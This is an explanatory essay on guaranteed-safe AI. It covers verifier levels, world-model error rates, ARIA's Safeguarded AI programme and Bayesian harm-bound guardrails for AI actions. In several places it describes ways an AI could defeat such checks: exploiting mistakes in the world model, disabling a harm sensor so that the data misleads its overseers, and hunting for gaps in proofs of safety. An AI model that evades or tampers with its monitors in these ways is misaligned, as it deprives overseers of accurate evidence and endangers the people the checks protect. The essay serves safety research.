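In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described agents that choose between actions, including bets on distant digits of pi, without knowing all of logic. Such an agent keeps testing efficient strategies that each come with a claimed reward, and follows those that deliver it. Its guarantees also concern the long run. The result about deadlines covers every logical inductor, not just one slow algorithm, so anyone who wants a guarantee by a fixed date has to use something other than logical induction or ask about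 less than the whole of mathematics. Some researchers have narrowed the question to a single neural network, and look for estimates of its behaviour that could stand in for a proof. Others work on infra-Bayesianism, which replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them.

Such probabilities may also depend on who assigns them. Doron Zeilberger suggested that mathematicians might one day publish "semi-rigorous" proofs, which establish a theorem only with high probability. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, modelled fair bets on unproved statements and concluded that such proofs would have an unavoidable subjective element. Logical induction also has a subjective element, because two logical inductors that start with different lists of traders will eventually agree about every theorem but can disagree on a given day about any statement that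 nobody has yet proved or refuted.

### Comparison with a harm bound

Guaranteed-safe AI also accepts probabilities where Friendly AI had looked for proofs, but it aims to bound the probability of one specified harm, under stated assumptions, at the time when somebody has to decide whether to use the system. A logical inductor's guarantee is about all efficient traders in the long run, and gives no figure for a particular sentence on a particular day. Logical uncertainty still matters for harm bounds, because calculating the exact probability of harm in a detailed world model may take too long. A verifier therefore often has to estimate that probability, and the error in the estimate is a matter of logical uncertainty.

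*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) accounts for such errors, which it calls "computational uncertainty". It considers an AI that estimates probabilities it lacks the computing power to calculate exactly, and assumes that the error stays within a limit δ with probability above 1 − β. Suppose the AI estimates the probability of some harm at 0.002, and δ is 0.001. The exact probability is then at most 0.003, unless the error exceeds the limit. If β is 0.01 and nothing is known about the cases in which the error exceeds the limit, we have to assume that harm is certain in those cases. The overall bound is then 0.003 + 0.01, or 1.3 percent, and most of it comes from β.

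A statement like this can give a guarantee for a particular day, which no theorem about logical inductors in general can do, but somebody has to establish δ and β. The result about deadlines shows that, for a logical inductor, no program can calculate a comparable limit that covers every theorem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires less, since its δ has to hold only for a chosen family of questions. More computing power should reduce δ, but to quote a bound, a developer needs to know how large δ still is.

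## What does guaranteed-safe AI guarantee?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a shared name for several research plans that began separately. At the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark realised how similar their plans were. In May 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues published a paper defining what the plans have in common. Under all of them, an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee about its effects and an argument for that guarantee that other people can check.

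They consider testing too weak for this purpose, since users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed testing. They compare AI safety with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, they report, but a better theory of structures brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

### The definition

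Under the paper's Definition 3.1, a guaranteed-safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. There can be several world models or specifications, with or without probabilities attached to them. The definition sets three conditions:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
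2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability, a statement about what happens in the limit, or something comparable.
3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification. If possible, it errs towards including too much.

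Guaranteed-safe AI aims to guarantee what an AI's outputs will do in the world, without proving anything about its goals. Friendly AI writers, by contrast, hoped to prove something about an AI's goals and declined to guarantee what would happen in the world. In guaranteed-safe AI, the AI can remain a black box because a verifier has to approve an output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to "boxing", an older idea for keeping an AI harmless by limiting its channels to the outside world, with verification as the barrier. Their design requires a model of the outside world, but nobody has to read the AI's intentions.

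### The definition in symbols

An appendix states the definition formally. Let S be the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions the AI can take, and O the set of observations it can make.

- A policy π gives the AI's behaviour for every possible history of observations and actions.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. In symbols, m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), where Δ stands for "probability distributions over" and P for "sets of".
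- A specification ψ gives every pair of a policy and a world model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V computes or estimates that value. Its answer is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, such as an interval.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer V(π, m) lies within some permissible set.

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross four streets. In its world model, the chance of hitting somebody at each crossing is between one and three in ten million, depending on how pedestrians behave, which the model leaves open. Let ψ be the lowest probability, over all the behaviour the model allows, that the robot completes the delivery without hitting anyone. This is about 1 − 4 × 0.0000003, or 0.9999988. If ψ must be at least 0.999999, the robot fails, because its chance of a collision could be 1.2 in a million. With only three crossings, the chance is at most 0.9 in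 a million, and the robot passes if the verifier is precise enough. If the verifier can establish only that ψ lies between 0.99999 and 1, even the robot with three crossings has no guarantee yet.

The model returns a set of distributions because some things, above all human behaviour, are too complicated to predict with a single distribution. Mitsch and colleagues did something similar when they let the obstacles in their model move in any way up to a top speed. Such sets of distributions are called credal sets and have their own theory.

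The formal version leaves out much of what makes Definition 3.1 demanding. It does not fix the permissible set, and if every number from 0 to 1 is permissible, every system qualifies. It also contains no symbol for the real world, so it cannot express the condition that the model must cover every relevant effect. A robot verified in a model that doesn't include running children could meet the formal definition and still break that condition.

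### Eleven levels of verification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 according to how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
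| 4 | Picks new test inputs in response to the system's earlier outputs |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to pick inputs |
| 6 | Estimates probabilities with a method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Does the same, but searches first where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Establishes a number that the probability of failure does not exceed in the world model |
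| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Formal proof belongs to level 9, as the special case in which the probability bound is zero. The guarantee that Friendly AI writers hoped for is now one end of a range, and a bound of one in a million belongs to the same level. That bound also needs a proof, but the theorem to be proved includes a probability.

An estimate that converges only in the limit ranks lower, at level 6 or 7, because it may still be far off when somebody needs it. For example, there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. A verifier that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 0.03 percent. It would eventually test them all, but too late to be useful. Logical inductors have the same weakness, since their prices converge with no guaranteed time limit.

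At level 8, a verifier can stop early and report a bound based on the cases it has checked. Suppose a controller's only input is a 20-bit number, which has 1,048,576 possible values, all equally likely. If a million of them have been checked and caused no failure, the other 48,576 could still be dangerous, so the probability of failure is at most about 4.6 percent. Random sampling, such as counting collisions in test deliveries, often gives a useful figure much sooner, but the sample may be misleading, a risk that a level 9 bound does not carry within its model.

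Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. Yet Definition 3.1 also covers guarantees that hold only in the limit, so a system can satisfy it without a guarantee they consider strong. The appendix allows a verifier that never finishes and keeps refining its answer. (The printed condition has the interval growing over time instead of shrinking, presumably by mistake.) Judging how strong a guarantee is when a system is called "guaranteed safe" therefore requires knowing its level.

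### Proving a bound above zero

A simple example shows how to prove a level 9 bound for a system that can fail. A robot stands ten centimetres from a kerb, which is the pavement's only edge in the model. Every second, its wheels slip with probability at most one third and carry it one centimetre nearer the kerb. Otherwise it steers one centimetre away. Nobody can prove that it will never reach the kerb, because it could slip ten times in a row.

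Now give the robot a score of 2⁻ᵈ when it is d centimetres from the kerb. The score is 1 at the kerb and 1/1,024 at the start. A slip doubles the score and a correction halves it, so from a score of s, the average score one second later is at most

⅓ × 2s + ⅔ × ½s = s.

The average score starts at 1/1,024 and never rises. A robot that reaches the kerb has a score of 1, so if the chance of ever reaching it were more than 1/1,024, the average would have to rise above its starting value. The chance is therefore at most 1/1,024, however long the robot drives.

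Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. Anybody can check the one line of arithmetic, even if the right score was hard to find. A model proof is the case in which the score starts at zero, because if its average starts at zero and cannot rise, the score has no chance of reaching 1. The induction by Mitsch and colleagues in effect scores a situation 0 if the gap is large enough and 1 otherwise.

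The bound depends on the one-third chance of slipping. On ice, the wheels might slip half the time. The average score would then rise, the argument would fail, and the robot would be certain to reach the kerb eventually.

### World models and specifications

The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions about the world that are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 uses machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against existing science, and level 3 adds a full audit by human experts. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can combine levels. For example, it can have a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

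Specifications are rated on a scale from 0 to 7. Near the bottom, a black-box AI interprets instructions in ordinary language. At level 3, people write formal rules for limited properties such as avoiding collisions, and at level 7 the specification covers everything people might want in all contexts. A Friendly AI would have needed something close to level 7, whether its programmers wrote the specification or the AI worked it out for itself. Level 3 can be enough for a guaranteed-safe system with a narrow job.

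The definition is therefore much harder to meet for some tasks than for others. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The new program has to behave like the old one and avoid certain security flaws, and the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The verified compiler CompCert shows that something similar is feasible. Another of their examples is a "climate agent" that designs ways to stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. Its world model would have to predict how the climate responds to each intervention, and no existing climate model could support a guarantee of that kind.

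Even a modest task can be hard to specify, such as Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would avoid this, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Builders could also use a simpler measure that correlates with harm, but the correlation may break down once an AI optimises for the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

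### What the model's errors do to the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building the model's uncertainty into the verification. They illustrate this with the formula from the delivery robot example, (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the maximum chance that the model is wrong at any one step and n is the number of steps. The table gives the resulting guarantee for a system that makes ten decisions a second.

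| Running time | Steps | ε = 1 in 10,000 | ε = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 17 minutes | 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 28 hours | 1 million | practically 0 | 37% |
| 1 year | 315 million | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At ten steps per second, a model that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 supports a guarantee of only 37 percent after 17 minutes. To support a 99 percent guarantee for a year, the model could be wrong at most about once in 31 billion steps.

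These figures are minimums. A model can be wrong about a pedestrian's speed without anybody getting hurt, so the robot's chance of avoiding harm may be higher than 37 percent. The proof and the error rate together guarantee only that its chance of causing harm is at most 63 percent.

Multiplying also requires that the limit ε holds at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps. If we know only that each step by itself has an error probability of at most ε, we have to add the error probabilities, and the guaranteed probability of no errors in n steps is 1 − nε. After 10,000 steps, this is still 99 percent if ε is one in a million, but if ε is one in 10,000, it is zero and guarantees nothing.

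The error rate can also depend on the AI. An AI that searches for plans that look good in the model will tend to find ones that exploit the model's mistakes, much as it might exploit a loose definition of harm. Engineers who measured the error rate on ordinary behaviour could then greatly underestimate it.

Yudkowsky hoped that proof would replace a million separate doubts about an AI's rewrites of its own code with a single doubt about the logic. Proof can't do this for a world model, because each new step may bring a situation that the model describes badly.

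Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying the system for a short period only and having it shut down at the end unless it passes verification again. They also propose a monitor that detects signs that the model is wrong and hands control to a simpler backup, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous. Short periods help only if something catches the errors between them, since the guarantees for a hundred periods of 100 steps still multiply to 37 percent. The monitor therefore has to detect situations that the model's builders didn't think of, before those situations cause harm.

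Critics may doubt that anyone can model such a complex world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in part, that every other way of making AI safe also relies on assumptions about the world.

### Proof or probabilities?

The definition is broad enough for people who disagree about what a guarantee should be. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both signed the 2024 paper, had argued for proof a year earlier in *Provably safe systems* because an AI may be hostile. If no proof of safety exists, they wrote, a malicious AI will very probably find the weaknesses and exploit them. On this view, a small probability of failure is not very reassuring. A lock that one wrong key in a million can open is adequate against people who try keys at random, but not against somebody who can work out which key it is.

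Tegmark and Omohundro propose that every program come with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would not run a program without one. Most of the programs would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. An AI would discover how to do a task, and then it or another AI would turn that knowledge into ordinary code with a proof. Such checks would protect society at many points. If terrorists wanted to use AI to make and spread a virus, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating.

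Some of the specifications this needs are less simple than they look. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but that specification would admit a thief with a stolen password. "Safe for humans" is much harder to specify. They want software that refuses to synthesise a biological design unless the design is provably safe, whereas the DNA example in the 2024 paper requires only that the risk of harmful uses stay below a cautious bound. The bound is more realistic because the effects of a new sequence depend on biology that nobody fully understands, and a bound can account for that uncertainty. It is plausible, though, to prove that a synthesis machine never makes anything on a fixed list of known pathogens.

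Bengio starts from uncertainty about the world. In his approach, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, a neural network learns to estimate the posterior over rival theories, which can be causal models that people can inspect. A larger network or more training should bring the estimate closer to the exact posterior, and Bengio has looked for theorems that use this posterior to bound the probability of harm. The estimate would be at level 6 or 7 on the verifier scale unless someone could also say how large its remaining error is.

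The argument from hostile AI is strong where an attacker chooses the input, as in most computer security, because a probability averaged over ordinary inputs gives little information about the one an attacker will pick. But the argument also counts against proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people have hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. An intelligent attacker would look for such gaps in the model rather than try to break the theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware and its sensors, which would cover more of the system but still leave gaps in the model.

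### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple put these ideas into practice at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as director of a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Nora Ammann, who also signed the 2024 paper, now directs it and describes its original aims in the revised plan of May 2026 (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

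The programme had three parts. The first would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, for which the agency would give a non-profit organisation £18 million, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The third would test the results in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025.

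In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed and put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that AI companies would probably develop most of the necessary skills anyway, so a separate team seemed much less valuable.

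ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had rested on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which progress had falsified. Open availability matters because a gatekeeper protects people only from the systems placed behind it. By May 2026, Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. Dalrymple had become its technical adviser.

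In August 2026, the programme's research area, which Dalrymple had set out for ARIA in 2023, became part of a larger area called Trust Everything, Everywhere, according to a note on the page for Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). The note says that the original area's remit continues in full and that the change affected no active funding.

ARIA is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use, from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Such proofs are meant to reach level 9 on the verifier scale with a bound of zero, in a world model that covers little more than a computer and an attacker. ARIA's programme set out to obtain numerical guarantees for AI in the physical world, but for now it is mostly funding proofs about software.

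ARIA is still pursuing harm bounds. Ammann wants tools that can express an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. For systems too complicated to analyse by hand, she proposes that AI search for certificates like the score in the kerb example, which a small trusted program would then check. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project on supermartingale certificates as still active. The agency cancelled the larger physical demonstrations before they could provide evidence for or against harm bounds, and its change of course was not a response to anyone finding the bounds unworkable. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

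## Can harm be bounded when the true theory of the world is unknown?

The proof about the robot near the kerb depended on a known limit on how often its wheels slip. But often several theories fit the evidence and nobody knows which is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives upper bounds on the probability of harm in this situation.

The argument starts from an imaginary committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which one. Before an AI acts, every member estimates the probability that the action will do harm. If the committee takes the average, it will underestimate the danger whenever the member with the right theory belongs to a worried minority. If the committee uses the highest estimate, it can't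 underestimate the danger, because the right estimate is no higher than that.

In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, and a large enough set of theories will always include one that predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its posterior probability. Suppose the delivery robot is about to cross a street and three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
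|---|---|---|---|
| A: traffic is normal | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B: drivers here often ignore the lights | 0.0999 | 0.02 | 0.001998 |
| C: the camera misses most cars on this street | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |

The products add up to the posterior average, about 0.003, while the most cautious theory gives 0.9. Whether the robot may rely on a figure below 0.9 depends on what it can assume about the true theory.

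The bounds are meant for a guardrail, a check that runs before every action and blocks it if the bound is above a threshold. Bengio proposes this guardrail in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* as an addition to pre-release tests, which are only spot checks. A guardrail's task is also easier than a tester's, because it only has to judge one action in one situation.

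### When there is enough data

Proposition 3.3, the first of the three main bounds, has four conditions:

- The observations are independent of each other and all come from the same distribution.
- The theories can be written in a list, which may be infinite.
- No two theories make exactly the same predictions.
- The true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero.

After some finite number of observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability always has a harm probability at least as high as the true one.

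The proof uses the fact that the true theory's posterior approaches 1 under these conditions, so it eventually becomes the highest and stays there. From then on, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability has a posterior no higher than the true theory's. Since its product is at least as large as the true theory's, its harm probability must also be at least as large.

In the example, theory B has the largest product, so the bound is 0.02. This bound is correct if A or B is true. If C is true, the real probability of harm is 0.9 and the robot needs more data, but the proposition provides no way to detect this.

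How much data it needs depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. The good camera misses somebody once in a thousand deliveries, and the poor one once in a hundred. If the camera is good, about 1,000 deliveries will typically shift the odds towards the right theory by a factor of 1,000. The builders would need about 22 million deliveries to distinguish equally well between miss rates of one in a million and two in a million.

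The first condition is also unrealistic for an AI that learns, because its past observations affect its actions, which in turn affect what it observes next.

### How far can the true theory fall?

If the observations are not independent, the posterior probability of the true theory may never approach 1. But it is unlikely to fall far below its prior, and the other two bounds rely on this.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner thinks it is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90 percent of the time. The true theory has a posterior of 1/2, whose reciprocal is 2. If the coin lands heads, the posterior falls to 5/14 and the reciprocal rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to 5/6 and the reciprocal falls to 1.2. Each outcome is equally likely, so the average reciprocal after the toss is still 2.

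The same calculation works for any set of theories and any kind of data. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior is a supermartingale, like the kerb robot's score, so by the same argument it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever growing twentyfold. The true theory's posterior therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of never falling below one twentieth of its prior. In general, for any δ between 0 and 1, the posterior stays at or above δ times the prior forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

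Bengio and colleagues show that nobody can improve this result without further assumptions. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a 5 percent chance, a rival theory gives it a 100 percent chance, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs, the posterior of the true theory drops to about a twentieth of its prior, and no later evidence can raise it.

Proposition 4.3 turns the result into a bound on harm. It still requires a list of theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero, but the observations may depend on each other in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and in every situation,

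true harm probability ≤ (largest product of posterior and harm probability) / (δ × prior of the true theory).

This follows because the true theory's own product is at most the largest one, and its posterior is at least δ times its prior.

The bound is often vacuous because it exceeds 1. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.01 on the true theory, the divisor is 0.0005, so the largest product is multiplied by 2,000. In the street example that product is about 0.002, which gives a bound of 4 on the probability of harm. A bound of 0.02 would require every product to be at most 1 in 100,000.

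### Dropping the implausible theories

Proposition 4.5 avoids this large factor by taking the highest harm probability among a limited set of theories. The theories are ranked by posterior, and a theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a small chosen number. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, so the true harm probability is never higher than the highest one in the set.

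If δ is again 0.05 and the true theory had a prior of 0.01, α must be below 0.0005, so the robot can use 0.0004. Theory C drops out because its posterior is only 0.0001. Theories A and B remain, and the bound is 0.02.

If the true theory had a prior of only 0.001, α would have to be below 0.00005. Theory C would then have to stay, and the bound would rise from 0.02 to 0.9. The data, the posteriors and the harm probabilities are the same in both cases. The bound changes because of a different assumption about how plausible the true theory was before anyone collected data, and nobody knows which theory is true.

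The 5 percent chance that the bound fails adds to the risk. If the guardrail allows an action whenever the bound is at most 0.02, the chance that it allows a given action and harm follows could be as high as 0.02 + 0.05, or 7 percent. For a total of one in a million, δ has to be below one in a million. With δ at half of that and a prior of 0.01, the robot could drop theory C only once the theory's posterior had fallen below one in 200 million. But δ covers all times at once, so this part of the risk doesn't grow with the number of decisions.

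### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated "bandit", a machine learning problem in which an agent chooses between slot machine arms with unknown payouts. The simulation was small enough for exact calculation. It had ten arms, and the agent could see which of ten possible features each arm had, but not which features paid. An arm's average reward was the number of paying features it had, and each actual reward varied randomly around that average. There were 1,024 possible sets of paying features, so the agent started with 1,024 theories, all equally likely.

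If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was set near the best arm's average reward, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Pulling an arm whose average reward equalled the threshold caused an explosion half the time. Episodes also ended after 25 steps, or if the guardrail rejected every arm. The table shows the results from 10,000 episodes.

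| Guardrail | Harm probability used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true one | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average | The posterior average | No deaths at strict limits, many at looser ones, and usually less reward than cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | That of the theory with the largest product | Few deaths, little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | The highest among many theories | Few deaths, little reward |
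| Proposition 4.5, middling α | The highest among fewer theories | Similar to the average |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Roughly that of the most plausible theory | Frequent deaths and more reward, until early deaths reduce it |

The guardrail that knew the truth still allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1 because the limit applies to each step. If every action has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is

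1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

To keep the risk for a whole episode at 5 percent, the limit per step would have to be about 0.002.

The theorem guarantees little for larger values of α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 percent guarantee requires α below about one in 20,000. With values that low, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. With intermediate values, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

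The experiment's setup also favours averaging, because the hidden list came from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. The harm probabilities that the agent calculated by averaging were therefore right on average. A cautious bound should be more useful when the prior is wrong, which the experiment did not test.

A separate test with random actions measured how often the bound from Proposition 4.5 was at least as high as the true harm probability. For larger values of α, it was high enough far more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually made the bound too low. The bound did well overall because it was high enough more often for less dangerous actions, where a guardrail matters less.

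### Caution without paralysis

The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is how to limit overcaution. A theory can agree with everything observed so far and still predict that the next harmless action will end in disaster. Evidence can't lower that theory's posterior probability relative to the true theory's until somebody tries the action, which the guardrail may forbid.

One solution is to let the AI ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the rule for keeping plausible theories in this setting. Its AI learns to imitate a person and keeps a set of plausible models of how that person chooses. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each. The AI takes the first action with probability 0.5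 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks the person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

One test used an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to demanding clients. The AI had about half a million models of the employee, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of roughly 12,300 client requests each, the AI asked for help about 490 times per run on average, and no client quit. So even a very small α need not stop an AI from acting, provided that a competent person is available and the models are simple enough to learn quickly.

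Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, extended the idea to an AI that pursues rewards. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the AI's prior also allows for a large negative reward, −L. Once the AI has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. When the value it expects falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. If L is 1,000 and the AI otherwise expects rewards of nearly 1, it hands over control when even its best plan carries about a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster.

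The AI also lets a mentor take over at random, so that it can learn strategies it would not have tried. The chance of this falls from 10 percent at step 1,000 to 1 percent at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the AI eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that, while acting on its own, it is never the first to cause an event that a sufficiently short program could recognise.

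This reduces the drawbacks of caution, and nobody has to define harm in advance. But it requires mentors who avoid harm themselves, and the theorem doesn't cover harms that only a long program could recognise. It also still assumes that the true theory has a prior above zero.

### What counts as harm?

The bounds treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and each theory must assign it a probability. Developers can describe harm in ordinary language instead of defining it formally, and the different interpretations of that description become part of the theories. But someone then has to provide data about harm and turn the description into something with a probability. Bengio and colleagues leave both tasks to future work.

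Data about harm usually comes from a device or person that records it. Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor in its bumper that reports collisions. Harm means hitting somebody under one theory, and the sensor reporting a hit under another. While the sensor works, the two theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. If the robot disables the sensor and then hits somebody, the data will favour the wrong theory.

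The method from Proposition 4.5 offers some protection here. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the set for as long as the sensor works. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. It must do so then, because the evidence becomes misleading once tampering succeeds.

### Who knows the prior of the true theory?

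Proposition 4.5 requires α to be less than δ times the prior of the true theory, but that prior is unknown. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below an estimate of it. They also argue that requiring a list of theories is not very restrictive in principle, since one can list all computer programs and give shorter ones higher priors.

Such a list could include a very accurate theory of the world, but that theory's prior would be tiny. If each extra bit halves a program's prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write, about as much as 125 characters of text, has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. An α below that would keep almost every theory that the data had not practically refuted. A broader list is more likely to include the truth, but it also makes the bound more cautious.

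An earlier result removes the need to guess. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, keep each theory whose posterior is more than δ times its *own* prior. Whichever theory is true, it meets this condition at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. In one simulation, an urn held 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, the method established with 95 percent confidence that most were green. It also works for continuous families of theories, such as every possible miss rate between 0 and 1, that cannot be put in a list.

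In the street example, this rule drops theory C if C's prior was at least 0.002 and keeps it otherwise. The drawback is that if a theory has predicted the data as well as the true one, the rule protects both equally, however far-fetched that theory seemed at the start. Proposition 4.5 can drop such a theory, but only by assuming that the true theory was more plausible to begin with.

Data alone can leave a wide range of predictions open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments work in ordinary patients. An observer wants to predict which treatment it will prefer for patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's preference for the second treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Each value is consistent with some causal model that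 fits all the data, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Only a prior or further assumptions could narrow the range.

### Computing the bound

The "oracle" in the title of the 2024 paper is a system that can calculate posteriors and harm probabilities. Exact calculation was possible for 1,024 theories about a bandit, but it isn't for realistic theories of the world. In an AI Alignment Forum post also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author agrees that obtaining the oracle is the hard part and describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

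Bengio wants to use neural networks instead. Bringing their estimates closer to the exact posterior takes more computing power but not more data, so this kind of safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. But a good estimate of the posterior is not enough to find the most cautious plausible theory. If a network samples 1,000 theories from the posterior, the chance that theory C is among them is only about 10 percent. A separate search for alarming theories would have to run before every action.

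Errors in the estimates are a further problem, especially if the AI proposing the actions learns to find them. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution that works with any forecaster that predicts each observation in advance. With δ at 0.05, the method drops a theory once the forecaster has given the observed data more than 20 times the probability that the theory gave it.

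Suppose a forecaster always gives heads a 60 percent chance. If 60 of 100 tosses land heads, the forecaster gave those results about 7.5 times the probability that the fair-coin theory did, which isn't enough to remove that theory from the set. After 120 heads in 200 tosses, the factor is about 56 and the theory is removed. The true theory has at least a 95 percent chance of never being removed, however bad the forecaster is. A bad forecaster only makes the set larger and the harm bound more cautious. This method doesn't need an exact posterior, but somebody still has to find the theory in the set that gives harm the highest probability and calculate that probability correctly.

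### When the true theory is missing

All these bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered and started with a probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen when this assumption fails. The coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two theories, for example that it lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which drifts up and down without limit.

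After 10,000 tosses, there is about an 85 percent chance that heads and tails differ by at least 20. If they do, the reasoner is more than 99.9 percent sure of one of the two wrong theories, and it will later become just as sure of the other. If heads means harm, the true probability of harm is 0.5, but the reasoner's "upper bound" is 0.4 whenever it has dropped the 60 percent theory.

With independent data, the posterior usually settles on the available theories closest to the truth. But closeness depends on all the observations, and harmful events may be a tiny fraction of them. For example, the theory that best predicts ordinary traffic can be badly wrong about accidents.

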